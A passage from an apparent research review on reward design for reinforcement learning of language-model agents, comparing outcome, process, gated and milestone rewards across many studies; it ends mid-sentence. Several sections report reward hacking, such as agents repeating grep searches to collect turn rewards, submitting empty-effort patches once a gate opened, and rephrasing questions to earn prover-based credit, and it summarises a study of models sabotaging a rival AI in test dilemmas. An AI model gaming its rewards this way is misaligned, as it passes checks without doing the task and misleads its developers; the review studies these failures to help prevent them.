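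Entropy should be interpreted with particular caution. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that it generally fell under standard GRPO, as it did for Qiu and colleagues, but that two methods designed to encourage variety raised it substantially without a matching improvement in reasoning. Entropy can rise because of random wording as well as new ideas. The paper therefore also measures how much a model's correct answers differ from one another, which is closer to what people usually mean by a range of solutions.

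Shaping can reduce variety even when it doesn't target the content of an answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that format rewards may narrow the ways a model expresses itself. It also describes a way to counter the loss of variety in outcome-only training without scoring intermediate steps, by giving a bonus to final answers that have rarely come up before.

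Some dense rewards hurt performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks alike, which is a different problem from narrowness. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a dense reward for making predictions. The success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 17.9% to zero on familiar tasks and from 18.6% to zero on unfamiliar ones. An overfitted model would have kept its score on the familiar tasks, so training as a whole seems to have broken down.

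The paper attributes much of the trouble to how GRPO handled the reward. In another set of runs, the prediction reward cut success on familiar tasks to 0.7%, while three runs without it reached 40.7% to 48.6%. When the researchers normalised with only the mean, the same reward gave 52.9% on familiar tasks and 40.7% on unfamiliar ones. Filtering out groups in which every attempt had failed also restored most of the success. This fits the earlier example, in which GRPO's scaling gave the bonus for opening the right file as much weight as a success.

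### Rewards fitted to one training setup

A reward can itself be brittle, working with one training method and failing with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

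A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 such rewards by the true score the agent achieved, then changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings barely correlated with each other (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order). When they compared 107 rewards across four learning algorithms, most correlations were also close to zero. For two of those algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best reward was the plain one that gave credit only for not being hungry.

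Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped theirs. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in easy layouts. The researchers counted 15 of them as having overfitted, because an earlier reward did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, since it could count a participant as overfitting because of results with an algorithm they never meant to use.

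The participants' rewards were also brittle in the strict sense, because they failed more often when the layout changed. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but with food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant gave the agent 0.5 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. When the food was far away, the best plan under that reward was to keep drinking and stay hungry, collecting 0.5 a step. Most participants had ranked the situations by how good they were, without working out what the rewards would add up to over a whole attempt.

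This result comes from one tiny world without language models, so the percentages can't be applied to modern training runs. The mechanism carries over more easily, because a developer who adjusts a bonus until one model learns well also fits it to that model, algorithm and settings. The staged travel reward may be an example, since it did well out of domain at 3 billion parameters but badly at 1.5 billion.

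### Training on cases like the test

Narrowness is easy to miss when the test resembles the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from safety training at Anthropic. The test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. The team wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned a model on responses that declined the unethical option, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and more data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

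However, training on these dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A different dataset, in which the model advises users facing their own dilemmas, produced the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much text, and did better in an audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to the test can make problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them.

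The experiment compares kinds of training data, mostly through imitation, and doesn't vary how dense a reward is. But it shows how narrowly targeted training can improve a score without improving the wider behaviour it is meant to measure. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't change the reward. In some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, adding varied instructions and tool descriptions that the model didn't need substantially reduced misbehaviour on the dilemmas.

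Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, show a similar dependence on the range of training tasks. They trained a very small model, with 107 million parameters, on logic puzzles about people, objects and events. In their main experiments, they varied the mix of difficulty levels in training and kept the reward the same. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a right answer earned 0.2, plus another 0.8 if the reasoning was also right.

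The same reward had different effects on different puzzles. For three kinds of puzzle, the model kept about 50 to 70% of its gains at difficulty levels it hadn't trained on. For puzzles that asked it to work backwards to a missing event, it often did worse at the untrained levels than it had before reinforcement learning. On analogy puzzles, its success rate rose much more with one attempt than with 128, a sign that it had settled on one dominant pattern.

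### How strong is the over-shaping claim?

The claim that denser rewards generally make models narrower is weak. Its best support is the 7-billion-parameter travel planner, and even there the sparsest reward was not the safest. The household robot and the data analyst both did better with denser rewards, on measures that should have exposed narrowing. It is more defensible to say that strong pressure to score well on one task can weaken a model's other abilities, and that detailed partial credit sometimes makes this worse.

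The studies disagree partly because they changed different things. Wu and colleagues added partial credit to a single final score, which GRPO spread evenly over the attempt. Chen and colleagues gave rewards during the attempt and trained a second model to estimate what would follow each turn. A more detailed score for the final plan may teach a model the format of the checks, while a well-timed reward may teach it which action helped. This would explain the difference in results, but neither team tested it.

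How far training moves a model from its starting point could also matter more than which reward it uses. Wu and colleagues removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so nothing directly kept the 7-billion-parameter model from losing its earlier question-answering skill. Restoring the penalty, or comparing models at equal success on the travel task, would show whether the densest reward is itself harmful or just pushed the model further. A convincing test would train the same starting model separately with outcome rewards, partial credit and step rewards, repeat each run several times, and measure performance on unfamiliar tasks and pass@k at large $k$.

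## Which tasks and models gain from intermediate rewards?

Existing comparisons don't meet that standard, but there are enough of them to look for a pattern. Step rewards might help most on long tasks, with models that rarely succeed at first, with small models, or when the step judge is good.

### A small model on school mathematics

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps. Their outcome reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. Three other runs mixed the two:

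| Weight on process | Weight on outcome | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75 |

The untrained model scored 33.13%, but it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so part of every gain over that score may come simply from being allowed to reason first.

Accuracy rose with the weight on process, except that a weight of 0.1 did worse than none. Each result comes from a single run, so the dip may be chance. Another possible reason is that GRPO scales up even a small bonus when no attempt in a group earns the main reward, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also describes. With a weight of 0.1, groups of wrong answers would train the model only to match calculations, while mixed groups would train it mainly to get answers right. But the same scaling happens with a weight of 0.5, which beat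 the outcome reward.

A shortage of groups with both right and wrong answers probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap between the two pure rewards. If the model solved every problem a third of the time, 86% of its groups of five attempts would be mixed. The process reward may have helped because it drew on human-written solutions that the outcome reward never used. The last calculation in such a solution usually gives the final answer, so this process reward also measures much of what the outcome reward does.

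Contrary to the paper's abstract, its results show that process-only training led to less valid reasoning than outcome-only training. On 45 test questions, the reasoning was valid in 22% of solutions from the process-only model, 40% from the outcome-only model and 60% from the model with a 0.9 process weight. Even the share of correct intermediate steps, which the process reward directly rewarded, was lower after process-only training than after outcome-only training (64% versus 77%). The higher accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the model learned to reason better.

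### Step preferences for search agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, trained an agent called ReasonRAG that answers questions by searching for documents. They first had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, explore many ways to answer each question. To score a partial attempt, they completed it $k$ times and computed

$$Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

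where $v_i$ measures how well the $i$-th answer matches the reference, $n_i$ is the number of steps in that attempt, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. Suppose $\alpha = 0.9$ and two of four completions are right. If they take 3 and 5 steps, the partial attempt scores 0.33, and if they take 6 and 8 steps, it scores 0.24.

These scores produced 13,289 pairs of a better and a worse next step. Zhang, Li and colleagues used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better step more likely relative to the worse one without collecting new attempts. They compared it with other training on the same model, measuring how often its answers matched the reference exactly, averaged over five sets of questions:

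| Training | Questions used | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.0 |
| Imitating the better steps | about 5,000 | 23.9 |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3 |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0 |
| Step preferences | about 5,000 | 34.5 |

ReasonRAG also narrowly beat Search-R1, an agent trained with outcome rewards on 90,000 questions, which scored 32.8%.

ReasonRAG clearly needed fewer questions than the outcome-trained model, but the two differed in more than their rewards, since ReasonRAG learned from GPT-4o's attempts and the outcome-trained model learned from its own. The low score for imitation suggests that copying GPT-4o wasn't enough and that contrasting good steps with bad ones mattered. Still, the number of questions doesn't include the work GPT-4o did on each one. The outcome-trained model also may not have reached its limit, since doubling its number of questions raised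 its score by more than ten points.

### Format and retrieval rewards

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested simpler additions to the outcome reward. A format reward depended on whether the agent had put its reasoning and searches between the right tags. A retrieval reward of 0.1 went to well-formatted attempts that gave a wrong answer but had found a passage containing the right one. These are the average scores on seven question sets for base models, which had learned only to predict text:

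| Model size | Training method | Outcome only (%) | With format reward (%) | With format and retrieval rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 31.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion | PPO | 43.1 | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 35.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The format reward can help because a search without the right tags never reaches the search engine. Models already trained to follow instructions needed it less. Across three model sizes and both training methods, it raised their average score in three of the six cases and lowered it in the other three. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter base model, a small weight on the format reward had little effect, and a very large weight made the final model worse.

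The retrieval reward lowered the average in three of four cases, and larger weights did more harm. Jin and colleagues argue that the reward was unnecessary because an agent usually has to find the right passage to answer correctly, so the outcome reward already encourages good searches. Their check for the right passage was also crude, since it looked only for the answer's text and would count a passage that mentioned the right year in another context.

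### Agents that search too much or too little

On longer searches, rewarding only correctness can lead agents to overuse tools. Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, describe agents that first learn to use their tools, then call them more and more often while reward and test performance fall. The agents end up repeating identical calls because the reward does not favour efficiency or variety.

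But Singh, Singh and Moturi reduced the repetition without changing the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter web search agent with a modified form of GRPO that drops problems the model has mastered, gives more weight to groups of attempts with mixed results, and reuses an earlier success when every new attempt fails. Responses averaged 5,000 tokens, compared with 9,000 under ordinary GRPO, and scores were higher on all four search benchmarks.

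They added a process reward only in a second stage of training. GPT-4.1 labelled each tool call as useful or redundant, and the attempt's reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1f + \max(1-\rho,\; 0.5) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.1f + 0.2\min\left(1, \frac{\Delta_S}{8}\right) + 0.2\min\left(1, \frac{\Delta_Q}{16}\right) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the format is right, and $\rho$ is the share of redundant calls. $\Delta_S$ is the number of useful searches minus the number of redundant ones, and $\Delta_Q$ is the same difference for pages read. A correct, well-formatted attempt with 5 redundant calls out of 20 earns 0.85. A failed attempt can earn at most 0.5, which requires at least 24 useful calls.

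Compared with further training on the plain reward, this raised accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8% on FRAMES and from 43.2% to 50.0% on WebWalker. On two other benchmarks, the gains were 1.8 and 0.9 points. Average length rose from 5,500 to 14,500 tokens, so the process reward made the agent search more in this stage. With the plain reward, the agent had stopped lengthening its searches even on harder questions. A search agent described in *What Broke & Why* also stalled on a correctness-only reward, levelling off at about step 2,000 below the performance of a smaller published agent.

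*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) is a clearer example of a reward that fixes a specific fault. Cues in the training problems taught agents to search the web when solving mathematics problems that required code, and the rate of needless searches rose by up to 39.2%. A dense reward based on whether each tool was necessary eliminated the effect.

### Scoring progress with another model

The search agents' judges relied on stronger models or known answers. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a weaker model can provide useful step scores. By then, automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%.

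Their method rewards a step for changing the chance that another model, called the prover, will solve the problem. They have the prover write solutions, cut each one off after various steps, and complete it many times to estimate the chance of success from each point. They then train a verifier to predict the change that each step causes:

$$A^{\mu}_h = Q^{\mu}_h - Q^{\mu}_{h-1}$$

where $Q^{\mu}_h$ is the prover's chance of success after step $h$. During reinforcement learning, they add a multiple of this change to the credit that the step gets from the outcome.

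Suppose the prover solves a problem 30% of the time from the start, and the model being trained writes four steps:

| Step | Prover's chance afterwards | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 55% | +0.25 |
| Restates the question | 55% | 0 |
| Makes an arithmetic error | 5% | −0.50 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0% | −0.05 |

If the reward were the prover's chance of success itself, restating the question would earn a reward of 0.55. When Setlur and colleagues used this kind of reward with strong provers, the trained models only rephrased the question.

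The choice of prover matters. If the prover is identical to the model being trained, the average update is the same as with the outcome reward alone. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere, so its chances barely change. A very strong one can recover from nearly any mistake, which makes good and bad steps look alike. One way to adjust its strength is to let the prover try several times and count it as successful if any try is right. Suppose a single try succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one:

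| Tries allowed | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

In experiments on searching for solutions, four tries generally worked best. In reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, which trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, a 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice for both. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy about six times faster.

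The progress reward also preserved more variety in the 2-billion-parameter model. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-trained model solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model it started from. The model trained with the progress reward solved more than the outcome-trained one at every number of attempts up to 128.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards (PRIME) needs neither step labels nor extra completions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, start with three copies of the same language model. One is the model being trained to solve problems, the second becomes the process reward model, and the third is a fixed reference. Token $y_t$ receives the reward

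$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\phi}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\phi}$ is the probability that the reward model gives the token after the preceding text $y_{<t}$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token to which the reward model gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference 0.3 earns about +0.07. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the token earns −0.14.

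Since the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, these logarithms add up to a score for the answer. Cui and colleagues train the reward model so that this total predicts whether the answer is right. That requires only outcome labels, but the finished model provides a score for every token. Each round of training then works as follows:

1. The model being trained writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers.
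2. An accuracy filter selects problems according to how often those attempts succeed.
3. The reward model scores every token of the attempts that remain.
4. The reward model learns from the same attempts, using the program's verdicts.
5. The method computes the advantages from token scores and from outcomes separately, adds them, and updates the model being trained.

The version described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) uses the average reward of the other attempts as each attempt's baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation.

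PRIME, the method developed by Cui and colleagues, updates the reward model in every round because a fixed one becomes easier to exploit as the trained model's answers change. They found these updates essential. On challenging mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME performed 6.9% better than one trained with outcome rewards alone, and its training was 2.5 times as sample-efficient.

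Step labels might not add much to this approach. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the type of reward model that PRIME uses, reports no further gain from also training on an existing set of step labels. PRIME still needs some successful attempts, because without them its reward model has no examples of a successful solution to learn from. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME also works only with pass-or-fail outcomes.

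### Gains that disappear when compute is equal

Intermediate rewards can make better use of samples without making better use of computing power. Singh and colleagues tested this in 1,668 training runs on six small models. They estimated a model's chance of success by having it finish its own partial solutions, then rewarded each segment of a solution for the change in that chance. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with outcome-only GRPO. It was 14.3 points less accurate when both had generated the same amount of text, including the extra completions, and 7.8 points less accurate when both had trained for the same time.

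Versions that need less compute trailed outcome-only training by less but still didn't beat it. In another study, Singh and colleagues gave four variants as much training time as outcome-only GRPO, and the variants finished between 1.1 and 5.2 points behind. The best two were close enough that they may be about equal to GRPO. A learned predictor of success, which needs no extra completions, also roughly matched outcome-only training for the same amount of text, but fell slightly behind once the researchers counted its training time.

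Training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time helped more, raising accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another. But outcome-only GRPO came within half a point of this method when its initial learning rate was doubled. A step reward may therefore beat an untuned baseline by a point or two only because the baseline was learning too slowly.

These results are compatible with Setlur and colleagues' prediction that scoring steps by the model's own chance of success would give the same average update as the outcome reward. Such scores can reduce noise but don't include another model's judgement. The solutions in these tests were at most 768 tokens long, so the findings may not apply to agents that take dozens of turns.

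### Deduction with no successes to learn from

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) studied problems that require following a chain of equations or logical rules. They removed or altered a link in half the problems so that no valid conclusion followed, and the model had to recognise this. On the equation problems, models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters almost never found the right answer when the chain had more than six links.

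Training with outcome-only GRPO tended to collapse when early attempts all failed. Fine-tuning on correct solutions, with or without GRPO afterwards, wasn't enough either. Liu and colleagues added a known correct solution to every group of attempts, so no group consisted only of failures. This stabilised training and improved results on both solvable and unsolvable problems. Starting with easier problems also worked well, but only when the difficulty was carefully chosen. A correct solution provides steps the model would rarely find, which a step score can't do because it only ranks what the model already writes.

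### What predicts a gain

The quality of the step judge seems to matter most. The judge has to be accurate and also add information that the outcome doesn't provide. That information came from reference solutions in the 0.5-billion-parameter study, from GPT-4o in ReasonRAG and from a different prover in Setlur and colleagues' work. The retrieval reward added little because good answers already depended on good searches. PRIME is the main exception, since its scores come from the same outcomes. Its results conflict with Singh and colleagues' finding that a predictor trained on outcomes brought no clear gain, but the two studies used different models, training methods and baselines, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

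Task length is a weaker predictor of the gain from intermediate rewards. Step rewards helped most on the longest of the video-editing tasks, and ERA's household robot gained more than its robot arm, which had shorter tasks. But the half-billion-parameter model gained ten points on school mathematics, where the tasks are short. ReasonRAG's advantage over outcome training on 10,000 questions was 2.0 points for questions that need one search and 0.2 to 5.3 points for sets that need several.

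When a model starts with a low success rate, intermediate rewards help only if they still score some failed attempts higher than others. The format reward could do this for base models that hadn't yet learned to call the search engine. If every completion fails, step scores that depend on at least one success can't separate better attempts from worse ones.

Model size is a poor predictor of whether intermediate rewards help. In one study, a model with only half a billion parameters improved, while in another, step rewards did worse on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters when the amount of text was held equal. Setlur and colleagues saw similar gains at 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for the travel-planning agents, the benefit of the densest reward was clearest at 7 billion.

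The studies disagree partly because they define step rewards differently. Palandye and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Singh, Singh and Moturi judged the process but combined the results into one score per attempt. Setlur and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues gave different steps different credit. Most of the positive results also come from papers proposing the winning method, while the broad comparisons by Jin and colleagues and Singh and colleagues found little benefit from rewarding retrieval or progress.

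Nearly all these experiments trained open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Larger models may have less need for intermediate rewards because they succeed more often from the start. But developers also give them longer tasks, where a single score for the whole attempt provides less information about which steps mattered.

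## How can a process constraint be added so that the outcome still decides?

Even an informative process reward can pull a model away from the task if it outweighs the outcome reward. The risk depends on the process reward's weight and on when the model can earn it.

### An added bonus and a gated bonus

Suppose the bug-repair agent can work in two ways. Method A fixes 60% of bugs, and a judge gives its steps an average process score of 0.4. Method B works more carefully and scores 0.8, but fixes only 50%. For simplicity, assume that each method's process score is the same whether or not it fixes the bug.

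Suppose method A fixes 60% of bugs and has a process score of 0.4, while method B fixes 50% and has a process score of 0.8. If the process score is added as a bonus with weight $w$, a method with success rate $p$ and process score $s$ has an average reward of $p + ws$. At a weight of 0.5, this is 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B, so training favours B even though it fixes fewer bugs. A gated bonus counts only when the fix is correct, which makes the average reward $p(1 + ws)$. At the same weight, this is 0.72 for A and 0.70 for B, so training favours A.

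A large enough weight reverses the order under either design. The two methods tie when

$$\text{added: } 0.6 + 0.4w = 0.5 + 0.8w \;\Rightarrow\; w = 0.25$$

$$\text{gated: } 0.6 + 0.24w = 0.5 + 0.40w \;\Rightarrow\; w = 0.625$$

Gating therefore raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. The threshold rises because the gate cancels the bonus in failed attempts, and B fails more often and loses a larger bonus each time.

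Developers seldom know these process scores in advance. If scores range from 0 to 1, the worst case is that A scores 0 and B scores 1. Even then, if A succeeds 60% of the time and B succeeds 50% of the time, A earns more reward on average as long as the weight is below 0.1 for an added bonus or 0.2 for a gated one.

Under GRPO, a small weight doesn't always mean a small effect. When every attempt in a group succeeds, even a tiny gated bonus determines the whole update, just as the bonus for opening the right file did when every attempt failed. The choice of design determines which groups the process score can influence:

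| Design | All attempts fail | Some succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | No signal | Outcome | No signal |
| Added bonus | Process | Both | Process |
| Gated bonus | No signal | Both | Process |
| Process score as a fallback | Process | Outcome | No signal |

In a mixed group, a gated bonus always gives a correct attempt more reward than a wrong one, but it can still discourage a correct attempt. Suppose the weight is 1, six correct attempts have perfect process scores, one correct attempt has a process score of 0, and one attempt fails. The six attempts each get a reward of 2, the other correct attempt gets 1, and the failed attempt gets 0, so the mean is 1.625. The correct attempt with a reward of 1 is below the mean, so training makes it less likely.

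### Gating with a weak judge

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used a gated bonus to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{outcome}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{outcome}} = 1]\, R_{\text{process}}$$

where the last term counts only if the program passes every test. $R_{\text{process}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the model's reasoning. To train the scorer, a larger model wrote reasoning for programming problems, then produced improved versions and versions with subtle flaws, and the scorer learned to prefer the better one of each pair.

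The average score on four programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% with format and outcome rewards, and 58.5% with the gated bonus. On LiveCodeBench, one of the four, the gated bonus raised accuracy on easy problems from 58.5% to 68.3% and on medium ones from 15.1% to 20.8%, but left it at 9.7% on hard ones. One would expect this pattern, because the model can earn the bonus only on problems it already sometimes solves.

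When Fan and colleagues removed the gate and simply added the process score, that score rose to almost 1.0 within 50 steps while the model's performance stagnated. Their soft gate, which multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, did better than addition but worse than the strict gate.

The scorer was unreliable. It picked the sound reasoning in 62.6% of 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. A strict gate may therefore make it possible to use a scorer that is too unreliable to use alone. The weight of 1 is above the threshold of 0.625 in the example, so this reward would have favoured method B. Accuracy rose anyway, presumably because better reasoning also produced more correct programs.

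### A gate that opened too early

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, studied bug-repair agents based on a 3-billion-parameter model. The reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, −1 for an empty patch, and −2 for never submitting. The agent could also receive up to 0.4 per turn for correct formatting, an error-free tool call, and the choice of tool. Five pointless but well-formed searches were therefore enough to cancel the penalty for never submitting.

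With all the rewards added together, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. The agent had learned to run the search command "grep" repeatedly until it ran out of turns. Sun and colleagues then withheld the turn rewards unless the agent submitted a patch that changed something. The submission rate rose to an average of 93.8% across three seeds after 75 steps.

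However, the agent fixed only 0.2% of the bugs, or one in 500, both before and after training. The gate opened for any non-empty patch, so the agent learned to submit patches but didn't get better at fixing bugs. Requiring a correct patch also avoided the collapse, but submissions rose more slowly. At a success rate of 0.2%, only about 1.6% of groups of eight attempts would contain a correct patch, so that gate almost never opens. The agent needed easier bugs or a stronger starting model more than it needed a different gate.

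### Process scores as a fallback

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, reversed the condition. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, their method is ordinary GRPO and the process reward model (PRM) has no influence. If every answer is right, the model learns nothing from the group. The PRM takes over only when every answer is wrong. If $r_{i,k}$ is its score for step $k$ of attempt $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, then step $j$ receives

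$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $c$ over all the steps in the group. Each step gets credit for its own score and for those that follow it.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Averaging their results over the six gives:

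| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, standard GRPO | 24.8 |
| Outcome only, a variant called Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of the PRM's step scores, always on | 10.0 |
| Product of the PRM's step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit, always on | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate accounts for most of the difference. Even when the step scores were simply multiplied together, adding the gate raised the result from 10.0% to 26.7%, about one point below the full method. In a separate test without a gate, adding the outcome reward to every step's score did not consistently improve results at any of the weights tested.

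Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains, averaged across benchmarks, of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively, and more than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark, the AMC competition. The smaller model scored only 1.2 points higher than it did with Dr. GRPO, which removes a bias from the standard method and uses no PRM.

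The fallback is also used often. The smaller model failed all its attempts on 45.6% of the training problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through them. A PRM is least trustworthy on these hard problems. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on a standard set of problems but much less well on two harder sets. Adding up later scores also favours long solutions, as with other summed step rewards. The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if every sum $c_{i,j}$ for a problem is shifted or rescaled by the same amount. But extra steps raise some sums more than others, so the proof doesn't rule out padding.

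### Making the process part of success

A developer can also redefine success so that a right answer counts only if the steps are right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on synthetic arithmetic problems, where a program knows every correct intermediate value. One version of the reward was a weighted mix,

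$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{pv}}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer and $R_{\text{pv}}$ is the share of steps that the program verified. The strict version was

$$R = \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{pv}} = 1]\, R_{\text{out}}$$

so a right answer with even one faulty step earned nothing.

One study trained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems with 15 to 20. Including the process in the reward raised the success rate on a single attempt by 4 to 5%. Weighting the outcome at 0.2 and the process at 0.8 gave the best balance, and the strict version also brought substantial gains.

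Giving process a weight of 0.8 would be reckless with a learned judge, but here the program's verdicts were exact. The test also counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were right, so the process reward measured part of what the test measured. The result supports rewarding sound reasoning when that is the goal, but it is weaker evidence on whether process rewards produce more right answers.

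The strict version makes rewarded attempts rarer. If 20% of attempts reach the right answer and half of those have sound steps, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one rewarded attempt falls from 83% to 57%.

### Milestones that a program can check

An agent may complete most of a long task and still fail. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) rewards partial progress by agents that operate Android apps. After a successful attempt, a language model writes an ordered list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", and revises it when the agent finds a better route. A small text-matching model compares each action with the next milestone, so the agent can't skip ahead or get credit for the same milestone twice.

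In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed attempt, step $t$ earns

$$\frac{k}{K} + \zeta m_t$$

where the attempt reached $k$ of the $K$ milestones, $m_t$ is how closely the action matched a milestone (0 if it reached none), and $\zeta$ is a constant. A weight multiplies this reward before it joins the outcome reward, and the weight shrinks as training goes on. A step in a failed attempt can't earn more than one in a successful attempt if the weight times $(1 + \zeta)$ stays below 1.

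Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 32.8% of AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. It completed 39.7% after training with outcome rewards, 36.2% with process rewards and 44.0% with milestones. On the 21 hardest tasks, outcome training lowered the number completed from 3 (14.3%) to 2 (9.5%), while milestones raised it to 4 (19.0%). Differences of one task are weak evidence about hard tasks in particular.

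Dropping the $k/K$ term from failed attempts lowered performance more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tried. Keeping the weight constant did no harm, unlike in the video-editing experiment. Perhaps an agent has less opportunity to overdo rewarded behavior with a short list of milestones than with a judge that can reward every turn. Fixed milestones written by people did almost as well as the adaptive ones, averaging 52.2% against 52.6% on two benchmarks. Fixed milestones would also work for an agent that never succeeds and so has no successful attempts to take milestones from.

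For bug repair, a useful milestone might be a new test that fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix. A program can check this by running the test on both versions, without relying on the agent's description of its work.

### Blocking an action or penalising it

If the task never requires an action, making that action impossible is better than penalising it. Making a file read-only, for example, requires no penalty weight, and the agent can't learn that tampering with the file earns more reward than the penalty takes away. The restriction should stay in place after training, because an agent that never had the option to tamper hasn't learned to refuse it.

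Some actions are useful in moderation, so a constraint may limit them, for example by capping the number of turns. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) points out that if attempts are cut off at the cap, training loses those that would have run over budget but still shown how to solve the task. Such attempts are valuable when successes within the budget are rare.

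*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a penalty for bug-repair agents instead. An attempt with $n$ turns loses nothing below a threshold $L$, and above it the reward changes by

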